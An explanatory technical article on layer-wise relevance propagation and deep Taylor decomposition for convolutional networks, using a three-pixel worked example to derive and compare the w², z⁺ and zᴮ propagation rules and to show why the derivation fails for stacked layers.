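# Relevance Attribution for Convolutional Networks: Why Layer Functions Are Approximated or Learned

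## Convolutional layers and relevance scores

Relevance attribution is a way to explain a single output of a neural network. It divides the network's score for one image, such as its score for "cat", among the image's pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, and the relevances displayed as an image form a heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that divide the score in stages. They work backward from the output one layer at a time, using a local formula to split each neuron's relevance among its inputs, until they reach the pixels.

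Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through a stack of layers that each apply the same small patterns of weights across the whole image. Researchers can derive by hand how to split relevance among the inputs of a single layer. For a stack of layers, the derivation needs a function that nobody can write down in usable form, so researchers substitute a simpler one, which they either assume or train.

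*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP in July 2015, both for neural networks and for an older type of image classifier built on statistics of local image features. It defined LRP by a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. That December, several of the same researchers posted a more principled derivation in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015). They obtained similar formulas by applying a first-order Taylor expansion to each neuron's relevance separately. The published version followed in 2017.

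LRP is still in use. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) ran it on two networks for drone images of floods, one that marks flooded areas and one that detects cars. They had to add a formula for layers that multiply one branch of the network by another. In one image, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. The relevances of its internal features differed from those of typical car detections, and the system flagged the prediction as an outlier. This is only one image from a pilot study, but people compute relevance maps to find errors of this kind.

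### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the input value underneath and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one output value. (Signal-processing texts would call this cross-correlation and reserve "convolution" for a flipped kernel. For a learned kernel the difference does not matter.)

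Take an input of three pixels, (2, 1, 1), and a kernel of two weights, (2, −1), that moves one pixel at a time, which is to say with a stride of 1. The kernel fits in two places:

h₁ = 2·2 − 1·1 = 3

h₂ = 2·1 − 1·1 = 1

The weights are the same at every position, so they are called shared weights. The receptive field of a neuron is the set of inputs that can affect it. The receptive field of h₁ is the first two pixels, and that of h₂ is the last two. Neurons in higher layers have wider receptive fields because each depends on several neurons that each depend on several pixels.

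Real inputs have channels as well as positions. A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue. The layer applies a separate slice of the kernel to each channel and adds the results. A layer usually has many kernels, and each produces its own output channel, or feature map. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, draw a layer that turns two feature maps into three with 3 × 3 kernels. This layer has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights, regardless of the image size.

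After computing the weighted sum, the layer adds a bias, a trained constant that is zero in the three-pixel example, and applies a nonlinear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Both sums above are positive, so h₁ and h₂ stay at 3 and 1. An input of (1, 3, 1) would give a first sum of −1, which the ReLU would replace with 0.

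A pooling layer often follows. It also slides a window across its input, but it summarises each window with a fixed operation instead of a learned kernel. Sum-pooling over h₁ and h₂ gives 4, average-pooling gives 2 and max-pooling gives 3. Pooling shrinks the feature maps and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

### A convolution is a matrix with many zeros

The two sums look different with all three pixels written into each:

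h₁ = 2·x₁ − 1·x₂ + 0·x₃

h₂ = 0·x₁ + 2·x₂ − 1·x₃

This is the product of a 2 × 3 matrix and the vector of pixels. A dense layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input, also multiplies its input by a matrix. The convolutional matrix differs only in that it repeats the same few weights from row to row and has zeros for pixels outside a neuron's receptive field.

The number of zeros in the matrix depends on the size of the image. For a 4 × 4 input and a 3 × 3 kernel, the case that Dumoulin and Visin write out, the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and 36 of its 64 entries are non-zero. The share of zeros rises quickly as the image grows. With a single-channel image of 224 × 224 pixels and the same kernel, each row has 50,176 entries, of which nine are non-zero, and the whole matrix has about 2.5 billion entries but only nine distinct weights. In practice, nobody stores this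 matrix. *The Convolution Exponential and Generalized Sylvester Flows* (2020) uses it only to apply linear algebra to convolutions. Conversely, *Deformable Butterfly* (2022) describes a dense layer as a convolution whose kernel is the same size as its input, so the kernel has only one position.

A rule for dense layers that splits a neuron's relevance according to the weights of its inputs applies unchanged to a convolutional layer. A pixel outside the receptive field has weight zero and receives no relevance, and a kernel weight used at a thousand positions counts as a thousand separate but equal matrix entries. Bach and colleagues therefore write their formulas for a general layer and note that convolution and sum-pooling are linear. ReLU and max-pooling are not linear, so any rule has to deal with them separately.

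### What a relevance score claims

In a linear model without a bias, the score is a sum, f(x) = Σ wₚxₚ, and the natural relevance of pixel p is its own term, wₚxₚ. This is how much the pixel contributes to the score for a particular image. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues contrast relevance with sensitivity, the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes. In the linear model, the sensitivity is wₚ for every image, even when the pixel is black and contributes nothing.

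In a linear model, a pixel's relevance is also the amount by which the score falls when that pixel is set to zero. This does not hold in networks with ReLUs. If the three-pixel network ends in sum-pooling, its output is 4. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 3. Setting the second to zero leaves it at 4, since h₁ rises by 1 and h₂ falls by 1. Setting the third to zero raises it to 5. The three decreases, 3, 0 and −1, add up to 2, which is only half of the output that a relevance method has to account for.

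Montavon and colleagues turn this demand into definitions. They consider a function f that is never negative, where f(x) = 0 means that the object is absent from image x, and they state three properties of a heatmap:

- It is conservative if its relevances sum to the output for every image: Σₚ Rₚ(x) = f(x).
- It is positive if no relevance is below zero: Rₚ(x) ≥ 0 for every pixel and every image.
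- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

LRP requires conservation at every layer as well as at the pixels, so the relevances in each layer sum to the same output. Consistency also requires the heatmap to be empty when the network detects nothing and f(x) = 0, whereas conservation alone would allow positive and negative relevances that cancel out.

Positivity is the more debatable requirement. It assumes that no pixel can count against the class, and not all LRP researchers want that. Bach and colleagues read a negative relevance as evidence against the object, and Samek and colleagues say an explanation's scores should have a meaningful sign. For a classifier of urban scenes, for example, buildings should score above zero and trees below. In the three-pixel network, the kernel contains a −1, so a brighter third pixel lowers the output, which a positive heatmap cannot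 show. Positivity seems better treated as a modelling choice that suits some functions than as a minimum standard.

Even the full set of conditions is weak. A heatmap that gives each of the d pixels the same relevance, f(x)/d, is consistent because it sums to f(x) and is never negative. So is one that gives f(x) to the first pixel and zero to all the others, for every image. On the three-pixel network, these heatmaps are (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) and (4, 0, 0), and neither uses the kernel to distribute the relevance. Montavon and colleagues offer both as a warning and conclude that no one can list every property a meaningful heatmap needs, so part of the specification has to come from the choice of algorithm.

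Bach and colleagues make the same point with a linear classifier. One formula that satisfies their conservation constraint divides f(x) in proportion to the absolute size of each term, so every input gets the same sign as the output, even if its term has the opposite sign. Another formula gives each input its own signed term plus an equal share of the bias. Both sum correctly, but only the second is plausible. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They locate LRP's assumption in its conservation rule, the decision about what quantity to pass backward and how.

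### Taylor decomposition and the general propagation rule

One principled way to choose a heatmap is to approximate the network by a linear function and read off the terms. This needs a root point x̃, a reference input at which f(x̃) = 0. The first-order Taylor expansion of f around it is

f(x) = Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ)(x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + ε

and the term for pixel p is the relevance Rₚ(x). The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to the pixel at the root point, and the difference measures how far the actual pixel departs from the reference. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out, so that the difference x − x̃ contains the building and nothing else. They trace the technique to Bazen and Joutard, who had developed it in 2013 as a generalisation of a method from econometrics.

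The remainder ε collects the higher-order terms. Most of them involve several pixels, so it isn't obvious which pixel to assign them to, and the method drops them. The heatmap is conservative only if they vanish. Samek and colleagues give f(x, y) = x·y as a case where dropping them gives a very poor result near the origin, because neither factor has any effect when the other is zero, and a sum of separate contributions can't capture this dependence.

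The root point is a free choice, and the choice matters. The output of the three-pixel network is

f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 2x₂ − x₃)

As long as both neurons are active, this simplifies to 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, with derivatives 2, 1 and −1. The black image (0, 0, 0) is a root, and expanding there gives the relevances (4, 1, −1). The image (0.5, 1, 2) is also a root, and expanding there gives (3, 0, 1). Both roots lie exactly where the neurons switch off, so the derivatives used are those on the active side. Each heatmap sums to 4 with no remainder, but the third pixel has negative relevance in the first and positive relevance in the second, and only the second is consistent. Bach and colleagues and Montavon and colleagues both recommend a root close to the actual input. By that criterion, (0.5, 1, 2) is the better root, because it is about 1.8 from the input and the black image is about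 2.4 away.

LRP can do without a root point. Its propagation rules, the formulas that divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs, mostly share one form:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ ) · Rₖ

Here k runs over the neurons of the upper layer, whose relevances Rₖ the backward pass has already computed. The term zⱼₖ is how much the lower neuron j contributed to neuron k, and the inner sum runs over all the inputs of k. For each k, the fractions add up to 1, so the layer conserves total relevance. If the denominator also contains a bias, the bias absorbs some of the relevance and conservation becomes approximate.

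The simplest choice for zⱼₖ is the input times the weight, xⱼwⱼₖ. In the three-pixel network, sum-pooling passes a relevance of 3 to h₁ and 1 to h₂. The first pixel contributes 4 to h₁ and the second contributes −1. For h₂, the second pixel contributes 2 and the third contributes −1. The second pixel's relevance is −1 + 2 = 1, so the heatmap is (4, 1, −1), the same as the Taylor heatmap for the black image. Other definitions of zⱼₖ give other rules and heatmaps.

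Pooling layers fit the same scheme. If sum-pooling adds h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1 to give 4, the two neurons receive relevance in the ratio 3 to 1. For max-pooling, Bach and colleagues treat the maximum as the limit of a generalised mean with exponent p, under which the shares are proportional to 3ᵖ and 1ᵖ. The larger neuron receives 3/4 of the relevance at p = 1, 9/10 at p = 2, and all of it as p approaches infinity. In practice, programmers assign all the relevance to the larger neuron without computing the limit.

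### What remains unknown after training

The kernel values are not known before training. An optimiser adjusts them on labelled images until the network classifies well. After training, each kernel is stored as numbers, such as (2, −1), so anyone with the model file can write down exactly what each layer computes.

The relevance function maps a layer's activations to the relevance of a neuron above it. The layer-by-layer version of the Taylor method needs this function because relevance is the quantity the expansion divides. In the three-pixel network, the relevance of h₁ is h₁ itself, or max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). With many layers above, the function is more complicated because the same activations also determine every higher activation, the output, and how the backward pass redistributes that output. Samek and colleagues point out that relevance is still a deterministic function of the lower activations,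 since every step is deterministic. One can compute its value for any given image by running the network forward and the rules backward. But even knowing every kernel does not provide an expression simple enough to expand around a root point. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace the relevance function with a relevance model, a simpler function whose output they know how to decompose.

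## Deriving relevance by hand for one layer

The relevance function has a simple formula in one useful case, a network with a single ReLU layer followed by sum-pooling. Montavon and colleagues work through it before turning to deeper networks, and it yields all the propagation rules they later use. They name the ReLU layer the detection layer because each of its neurons responds to a pattern in the input. With pixels xᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and biases bⱼ, the network computes

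hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

f = Σⱼ hⱼ

The three-pixel network has this form, with every bias at zero. Its input (2, 1, 1) gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and f = 4. The derivation first divides the 4 between the two detection neurons and then divides each neuron's relevance among the pixels.

### From the output to the detection neurons

The relevance of the output is the output itself, which is the sum of the detection neurons. Its derivative with respect to each neuron is 1, so a Taylor expansion around a root point (h̃₁, h̃₂) gives neuron j the relevance hⱼ − h̃ⱼ.

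A sum has many roots. The point (1, −1) is one, and expanding there would give each neuron a relevance of 2. But no image can produce it, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Montavon and colleagues require the root to be admissible, meaning that it lies in the set of values the layer can take as input. Non-negative numbers that add up to zero must all be zero, so the only admissible root is the origin, and

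Rⱼ = hⱼ

Each detection neuron receives its own activation as relevance. In the example, the relevances are 3 and 1, which are nonnegative and sum to the output. The conditions allow exactly one answer in this step, but not in the next.

### Finding a root along a search direction

Since Rⱼ = hⱼ, the relevance of a detection neuron is a known function of the pixels:

Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

Each of these functions gets its own root point. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. For an active neuron, the candidate root points are those where the weighted sum plus the bias is zero. They form a plane that separates the inputs that activate the neuron from those that don't.

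The ReLU has a kink on this plane, and the derivation uses the derivative from the active side, wᵢⱼ. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that any point on the active side would also work for a Taylor expansion. The derivation uses a point on the plane because the function is zero there, so the expansion has no constant term and the pixels receive all of the relevance.

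To pick a point on the plane, start at the image x and move along a line with direction v until the neuron reaches zero:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + t·vᵢ

Substituting this into the equation of the plane gives hⱼ + t·Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ = 0, and so

t = −hⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ

The difference between the image and the root is then

xᵢ − x̃ᵢ = vᵢ · hⱼ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ

Multiplying by the derivative wᵢⱼ, writing Rⱼ for hⱼ and adding up over the detection neurons gives the relevance of pixel i:

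Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ ) · Rⱼ

This is the general propagation rule with vᵢwᵢⱼ as the contribution of pixel i to neuron j. The direction v can differ for each neuron. The length of v cancels out, so choosing a rule for this layer means choosing a direction in which to look for the root.

The formula, like any rule of this form, conserves relevance for every direction except those parallel to the plane. Parallel directions never reach a root, and the denominator is zero for them.

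Positivity also requires that no product vᵢwᵢⱼ be negative. On the way from the image to the root, a pixel with a positive weight may therefore only get darker, and a pixel with a negative weight may only get brighter. Each pixel that changes must help to switch the neuron off. If a pixel changes in the opposite direction, its relevance is negative.

### Three rules for three kinds of input

Montavon and colleagues choose the direction according to the values that the inputs can take. If any real number is allowed, they take the root nearest to the image. The shortest way to a plane is perpendicular to it, which is the direction of the weights themselves, so vᵢ = wᵢⱼ. The result is the w² rule:

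Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( wᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ′ wᵢ′ⱼ² ) · Rⱼ

Squares are never negative, so neither are the relevances. In the three-pixel network, h₁ has a relevance of 3 and weights 2 and −1 on the first two pixels. The squared weights are 4 and 1, so the first pixel receives 4/5 of the relevance, or 2.4, and the second receives 1/5, or 0.6. The neuron h₂ has the same kernel one pixel further along, so it divides its relevance of 1 into 0.8 for the second pixel and 0.2 for the third. Adding each pixel's shares gives the heatmap (2.4, 1.4, 0.2).

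These fractions do not depend on the pixel values. A convolutional layer with this kernel splits relevance 4 to 1 at every position in every image, and the image affects the amount of relevance only through the activations. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016), a short workshop version of the derivation, describes the rule as sensitivity multiplied by saliency, where the squared weight measures how strongly the neuron responds to a pixel and the activation measures how much of the neuron's pattern is present.

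The nearest root can fall outside the range of possible images. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 2 and the first two pixels are both 2. Then h₁ is 2, and its nearest root has pixel values of 1.2 and 2.4, but 2.4 is above the maximum. Finding the nearest root inside the range would require solving an optimisation problem for every neuron. Montavon and colleagues instead fix a direction that always reaches a root within the range, even if a closer one exists.

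For inputs that are never negative, such as the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, they shrink all inputs with positive weights toward zero in proportion and leave the others alone. So vᵢ = xᵢ where the weight is positive and vᵢ = 0 elsewhere. By the end of this path only negative contributions remain, so the neuron must have switched off somewhere along the way. Writing wᵢⱼ⁺ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, this gives the z⁺ rule:

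Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ′ xᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ⁺ ) · Rⱼ

Inputs and the positive parts of weights are non-negative, so the relevances are too. Each neuron in the example has only one positive weight, so the first pixel receives all of the relevance of 3, the second receives all of the relevance of 1, and the heatmap is (3, 1, 0).

Bach and colleagues had already proposed a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, with two adjustable parameters, α and β. For non-negative inputs, the z⁺ rule is the same as theirs with α = 1 and β = 0. They chose the parameters based on the resulting heatmaps, and the Taylor argument gives a reason for this setting.

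Image pixels usually have a darkest value lᵢ and a brightest value uᵢ. For this case the search heads toward the image that suits the neuron least, with the darkest value at every positive weight and the brightest at every negative weight. The direction is vᵢ = xᵢ − lᵢ where the weight is positive and vᵢ = xᵢ − uᵢ where it is negative. The result is the zᴮ rule, with B for the box of allowed values:

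Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( qᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ qᵢ′ⱼ ) · Rⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

Here wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Regrouping the terms shows why the rule is positive:

qᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)·wᵢⱼ⁺ + (xᵢ − uᵢ)·wᵢⱼ⁻

In the first product neither factor is negative. In the second neither is positive, so that product cannot be negative either.

With bounds of 0 and 2, the first pixel contributes 2·2 = 4 to h₁ and the second contributes (1 − 2)·(−1) = 1, so these pixels receive 2.4 and 0.6 of its relevance. The second and third pixels contribute 2 and 1 to h₂, so they receive 2/3 and 1/3 of its relevance. Adding up each pixel's relevance gives the heatmap (2.4, 1.27, 0.33) after rounding.

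The zᴮ rule can assign relevance to a completely black pixel. It does so when the weight on the pixel is negative, because the pixel's darkness then helped the neuron fire. This seems sensible for handwritten digits, since the empty middle of a 0 is part of what makes it a 0. The z⁺ rule, by contrast, gives any input of zero a relevance of zero.

The bounds also affect the result. If the network and image stay the same but the pixel range is set to 0 to 10, the heatmap becomes about (0.92, 2.26, 0.82), and the second pixel is now the most relevant. A pixel value of 1 is now much further from the brightest possible value, so its darkness counts for more. Applying the rule to a real network therefore requires bounds that match how the pixels were scaled.

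### Four heatmaps for one image

A fourth direction runs straight from the image toward the black image, with vᵢ = xᵢ. The contributions are then xᵢwᵢⱼ, the simplest choice in the general propagation rule, and the heatmap is again (4, 1, −1). Without biases, this equals gradient×input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it. The heatmap conserves relevance but is not positive, because the path also darkens pixels with negative weights.

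The table below compares the four. Each root lists only the two pixels that the neuron can see.

| Rule | Root for h₁ (pixels 1 and 2) | Root for h₂ (pixels 2 and 3) | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (0.8, 1.6) | (0.6, 1.2) | (2.4, 1.4, 0.2) |
| z⁺ | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (3, 1, 0) |
| zᴮ, bounds 0 and 2 | (0.8, 1.6) | (0.67, 1.33) | (2.4, 1.27, 0.33) |
| gradient×input | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 1, −1) |

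Every heatmap sums to 4. Every root in the table is a real vector, has no negative entries and lies between 0 and 2, so each is admissible under all three descriptions of the input. The input range therefore does not determine which heatmap to use. Sixt and Landgraf note that, in general, the input domain does not determine a unique root, and conclude that there is no principled way to pick the roots and rules.

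The roots of h₁ are the points where the second pixel is twice the first. With bounds of 0 and 2, they run from (0, 0) to (1, 2), and the corresponding splits of its relevance run from (4, −1) to (2, 1). Requiring positivity removes the part between (4, −1) and (3, 0). The conditions therefore rule out some splits, such as giving everything to the second pixel, but they still allow a continuous range from (3, 0) to (2, 1).

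Preferring the nearest root does not lead to the rules Montavon and colleagues recommend either. On this image, the w² roots are the nearest and are admissible, but the recommended rule for pixels is zᴮ. On the image with two pixels at 2, the w² root for h₁ is inadmissible, so always using the nearest admissible root would require different formulas for different images.

It may be better to read the heatmaps as comparisons with different reference inputs. The third pixel has a negative weight and a value of 1, halfway between black and the brightest value. Compared with a black pixel, it lowered the score by 1, so gradient×input gives it a relevance of −1. Compared with the brightest pixel, it allowed h₂ to fire, so the zᴮ rule gives it 0.33. The z⁺ rule keeps the pixel's value fixed and gives it zero. All three expansions are correct, so the user has to choose the comparison that makes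 sense for the application.

Recent work still treats the location of the root as an adjustable setting. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) applies the same kind of expansion to classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. It places each reference point on a line segment, at a position controlled by a parameter η between 0 and 1.

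### A test on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues tried the one-layer method on 28 × 56 pixel images, each containing two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. It summed the activations of 400 detection neurons into one output. The researchers trained it to output 100 if a target digit was present and 0 otherwise, so that all positive images would have about the same amount of relevance to distribute.

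They compared four methods. The first, sensitivity analysis, uses the squared derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. In the three-pixel network this gives (4, 1, 1), which sums to 6, so it doesn't divide the score among the pixels. The second was an ordinary Taylor decomposition of the whole network around a single nearby root, though in practice the researchers accepted the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The other two were the w² rule and the zᴮ rule, whose bounds were set to −0.5 and 1.5 to match the values for black and white. The z⁺ rule could not be used on these pixels because black had a negative value.

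All four methods placed most of the relevance on the target digit. Sensitivity analysis gave uneven heatmaps, with considerable relevance at the empty image border. The single-root Taylor heatmaps were selective but incomplete. The w² rule gave similar but blurred heatmaps that did not line up perfectly with the strokes. The zᴮ heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the digit and lined up with it.

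The w² rule aligns poorly, probably because each neuron spreads its relevance over the same pixels in the same proportions wherever the ink is. The rule's root was also not guaranteed to be admissible here, since the pixels were bounded.

To test conservation, the researchers plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output for many images. To test positivity, they counted how often pixel relevances took each value. The single-root Taylor method gave mostly positive relevances but lost a large fraction of the total relevance. The w² and zᴮ rules conserved relevance and gave no negative values.

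The single-root method loses relevance because a sum of ReLUs is convex, so a linear approximation never lies above it. The first-order terms can therefore add up to less than the drop in the score between the image and the reference point, but never to more. If a neuron switches off halfway along the path between them, its contribution to the original score is lost, because its derivative at the reference point is zero. Giving each neuron its own root avoids this, because each expansion stops where its neuron reaches zero.

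For the w² and zᴮ rules, conservation and positivity follow from the algebra, so the experiment's plots mostly confirm that the code was right. The loss under the ordinary Taylor method is more informative, because the algebra doesn't give its size. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye and had no independent record of which pixels the network relied on.

Their supplement also compares the derived rules with the older LRP formulas on this network and on deeper ones. With some parameter settings, the older formulas left relevance on the distractor or put negative relevance on black areas. But they also produced sharper heatmaps and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. The researchers left the reasons for future work.

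### Biases and the root at the origin

The derivation assumes that no bias is positive. A bias of +2 on h₁, for example, would raise its activation from 3 to 5. The z⁺ rule darkens the first pixel to reach a root, but even with that pixel at zero, the activation is −1 + 2 = 1. It reaches zero only when the pixel is −0.5, so the root is not admissible. The formula still assigns all 5 units to the first pixel.

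The problem is worse with a black image, where the neuron's activation of 2 comes entirely from the bias. No pixel makes a positive contribution, so the z⁺ rule divides zero by zero.

Neither problem can arise when biases are zero or negative. If every contribution in the denominator is zero, the weighted sum cannot be positive, so the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to divide. The same argument covers the zᴮ rule if zero lies within the pixel bounds. The w² rule depends less on the bias condition because, with unrestricted inputs, every active neuron with a non-zero weight has a root.

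For the MNIST network, Montavon and colleagues started all biases at zero and kept them from becoming positive during training. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) recommend the same constraint in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* to anyone training a network to be explained this way. They add that negative biases leave fewer neurons active, which makes the neurons' relevances easier to separate. People who want to explain an existing network rarely have this option.

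Even when a bias is permitted, one must choose whether it receives relevance. If h₁ has a bias of −1, its activation is 2. The z⁺ rule assigns all of this to the first pixel, whose contribution was 4. The negative bias and the second pixel reduce the amount to be divided, but neither appears in the heatmap. One could instead let the bias absorb part of the relevance. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists the root point and the redistribution of the bias term as the two core design choices in deep Taylor decomposition.

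Montavon and colleagues give a different reason for the constraint. If no bias is positive, every detection neuron is off for an all-zero input, so the origin is a root of the whole network. They say this guarantees that ordinary Taylor decomposition can be applied.

Sixt and Landgraf object that it does not guarantee this. Their counterexample sets every bias to −1. At the origin each neuron's sum is then −1, and the output is zero as required. But every neuron is also off near the origin, so the derivative there is zero. An expansion at the origin therefore gives every pixel zero relevance and leaves the entire score in the remainder. They trace the failure to linear regions, which are connected sets of inputs on which a ReLU network is a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant). A first-order expansion is exact only if the root and the image are in the same region, and here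 the origin is in a different region from any image with a positive score.

The counterexample is correct and refutes Montavon and colleagues' reason for the constraint, but it affects the three rules much less. They search for a root separately for each neuron, starting from the image and stopping at the first point where the neuron reaches zero. With a bias of −1 on h₁, a search from the image toward black stops at pixel values of 2/3 and 1/3, well short of the origin. Using the derivative from the active side, the relevances are 8/3 and −2/3, which sum to the activation of 2. The 2016 workshop paper states the requirement more carefully than the original, specifying a root at a point within the active region where the output is nearly zero.

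If all biases are zero, the origin can serve as a root. Halving every pixel then halves every activation and keeps the same neurons active, so an image can shrink toward black without leaving its linear region. Montavon, Samek and Müller use this limit to derive gradient×input for ReLU networks without biases, including deep ones.

A single detection neuron is active for every input on one side of a plane, and a straight path from the image to that plane crosses no other boundary. In a deep network, the relevance of a lower neuron also depends on the layers above it, whose neurons can switch on or off along the same path.

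## Why the derivation fails for stacked convolutional layers

With a single detection layer, each neuron's relevance is its own activation, so the roots of the relevance function are easy to find. When another layer is added on top, the neuron's relevance is instead the share that the upper layer's propagation rule assigns to it. One can still write this relevance as a function, but can't expand it the same way as for one layer.

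### The exact relevance of a pooled neuron

Take a group of detection neurons hⱼ that a pooling layer combines into one value aₖ. Montavon and colleagues write the pooling as an Lᵖ norm, aₖ = (Σⱼ hⱼᵖ)^(1/p), which is sum-pooling at p = 1 and becomes max-pooling as p approaches infinity. The pooled neuron feeds several detection neurons in the next layer up, indexed by l, whose relevances Rₗ are already known. If the z⁺ rule handles that upper layer, the pooled neuron receives

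Rₖ = Σₗ ( aₖwₖₗ⁺ / Σₖ′ aₖ′wₖ′ₗ⁺ ) · Rₗ

Every numerator contains aₖ, so it factors out of the sum. Multiplying and dividing by Σⱼ hⱼ then gives

Rₖ = (Σⱼ hⱼ) · (aₖ / Σⱼ hⱼ) · Σₗ ( wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σₖ′ aₖ′wₖ′ₗ⁺ )

The derivation is exact so far. The summed activations have the same form as the output of the one-layer network. The pooling ratio, aₖ / Σⱼ hⱼ, is 1 for sum-pooling. For max-pooling over activations of 3 and 1, it is 3/4, and it stays at 3/4 if both activations double or swap. The last factor, a top-down term, is the relevance that the higher layers assign per unit of the neuron's activation.

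If the pooling ratio and the top-down term were constants, the one-layer rules would carry over, and the usual approximation treats them that way. In fact both change with the activations. Montavon, Samek and Müller write out the top-down term cⱼ for a ReLU layer without pooling:

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · ( max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ ) · cₖ

Here i runs over the neurons in the same layer as j. The cₖ on the right is the top-down term one layer higher, which contains its own sum of ratios, and so on up to the output. As long as the same neurons stay active, each ratio is one weighted sum divided by another, so the relevance is a ratio of polynomials. Putting everything over a common denominator can introduce a factor for every neuron in the layers above.

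Evaluating this function at a given image takes little computation, but finding its roots is much harder. None of the terms can be negative, so Rₖ is zero only if neuron k is off or if every upper neuron it excites has no relevance. An upper neuron has no relevance if it is off or if the neurons it excites have none. If neuron k excites ten neurons, each can lose its relevance in either of these two ways, so there are at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to bring Rₖ to zero without switching k off. Each involves a different set of conditions on the pixels. Many of these combinations may be impossible for any real image, and one can't tell which from the formula.

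### Two layers on the example network

Suppose the activations h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1 feed one upper neuron, with weights of 1 and a bias of −2:

u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2) = 2

This is now the network's output. The z⁺ rule ignores the negative bias and divides the 2 in the ratio 3 to 1, so h₁ receives 1.5 and h₂ receives 0.5. Each detection neuron is its own pool here, so the pooling ratio is 1. The top-down term, u/(h₁ + h₂), is 0.5 for both.

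To see how the relevance of h₁ changes, keep the second and third pixels at 1 and vary only the first. Then h₂ stays at 1. Writing t for h₁, the relevance is

R₁ = t(t − 1) / (t + 1) for t above 1

and zero for smaller t, because u is then off. The root is at t = 1, where the first pixel is also 1. The slope there, measured from the active side, is 0.5, and the distance from the root to the actual value is 2. A first-order expansion therefore recovers 1.0 of the 1.5. The curve steepens on the way up and reaches a slope of 0.875 at t = 3, so a straight line drawn from the root falls short.

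The root that the z⁺ rule used in the one-layer network does not work here. It darkens the first pixel to 0.5, where h₁ reaches zero. But u already turns off at t = 1, so the relevance of h₁ is flat at the root and expanding there recovers none of it.

The calculation for h₂ has a further complication. Its only positive weight is on the second pixel, so the z⁺ search lowers that pixel until h₂ reaches zero at x₂ = 0.5. But the second pixel also belongs to the receptive field of h₁, where its weight is −1. Darkening it therefore raises h₁ from 3 to 3.5. Along this path, the relevance of h₂ is

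R₂ = (2x₂ − 1)(x₂ + 1) / (x₂ + 3)

At the root its slope is 3/3.5, or about 0.86. Multiplied by the distance of 0.5, this recovers 0.43 of the 0.5. Brightening the third pixel to 2 also switches h₂ off and leaves h₁ at 3, but expanding at that root recovers only 0.33. In the one-layer network, every root of a neuron recovered all of its relevance, and the choice of root affected only how the pixels shared it. Here the choice also affects the total relevance the pixels receive. With the z⁺ search for both neurons, they receive 1.43 of the output of 2.

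Receptive fields overlap in convolutional layers when the stride is smaller than the kernel. With 3 × 3 kernels, a stride of 1 and 64 feature maps, a pixel that is not near the border affects 576 neurons. Changing that pixel to switch off one neuron can also change the other 575, and therefore the denominators that determine how much relevance the first neuron had.

### Relevance depends on the rule above

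The function t(t − 1)/(t + 1) depends on both the network and the z⁺ rule. A different rule at u produces a different function for h₁, even for the same network and image.

| Rule applied at u | Relevance of h₁ for t above 1 | Value at t = 3 | Recovered by expanding at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | t(t − 1)/(t + 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| w² | (t − 1)/2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| gradient×input, with −2 left to the bias | t | 3.0 | 2.0 |

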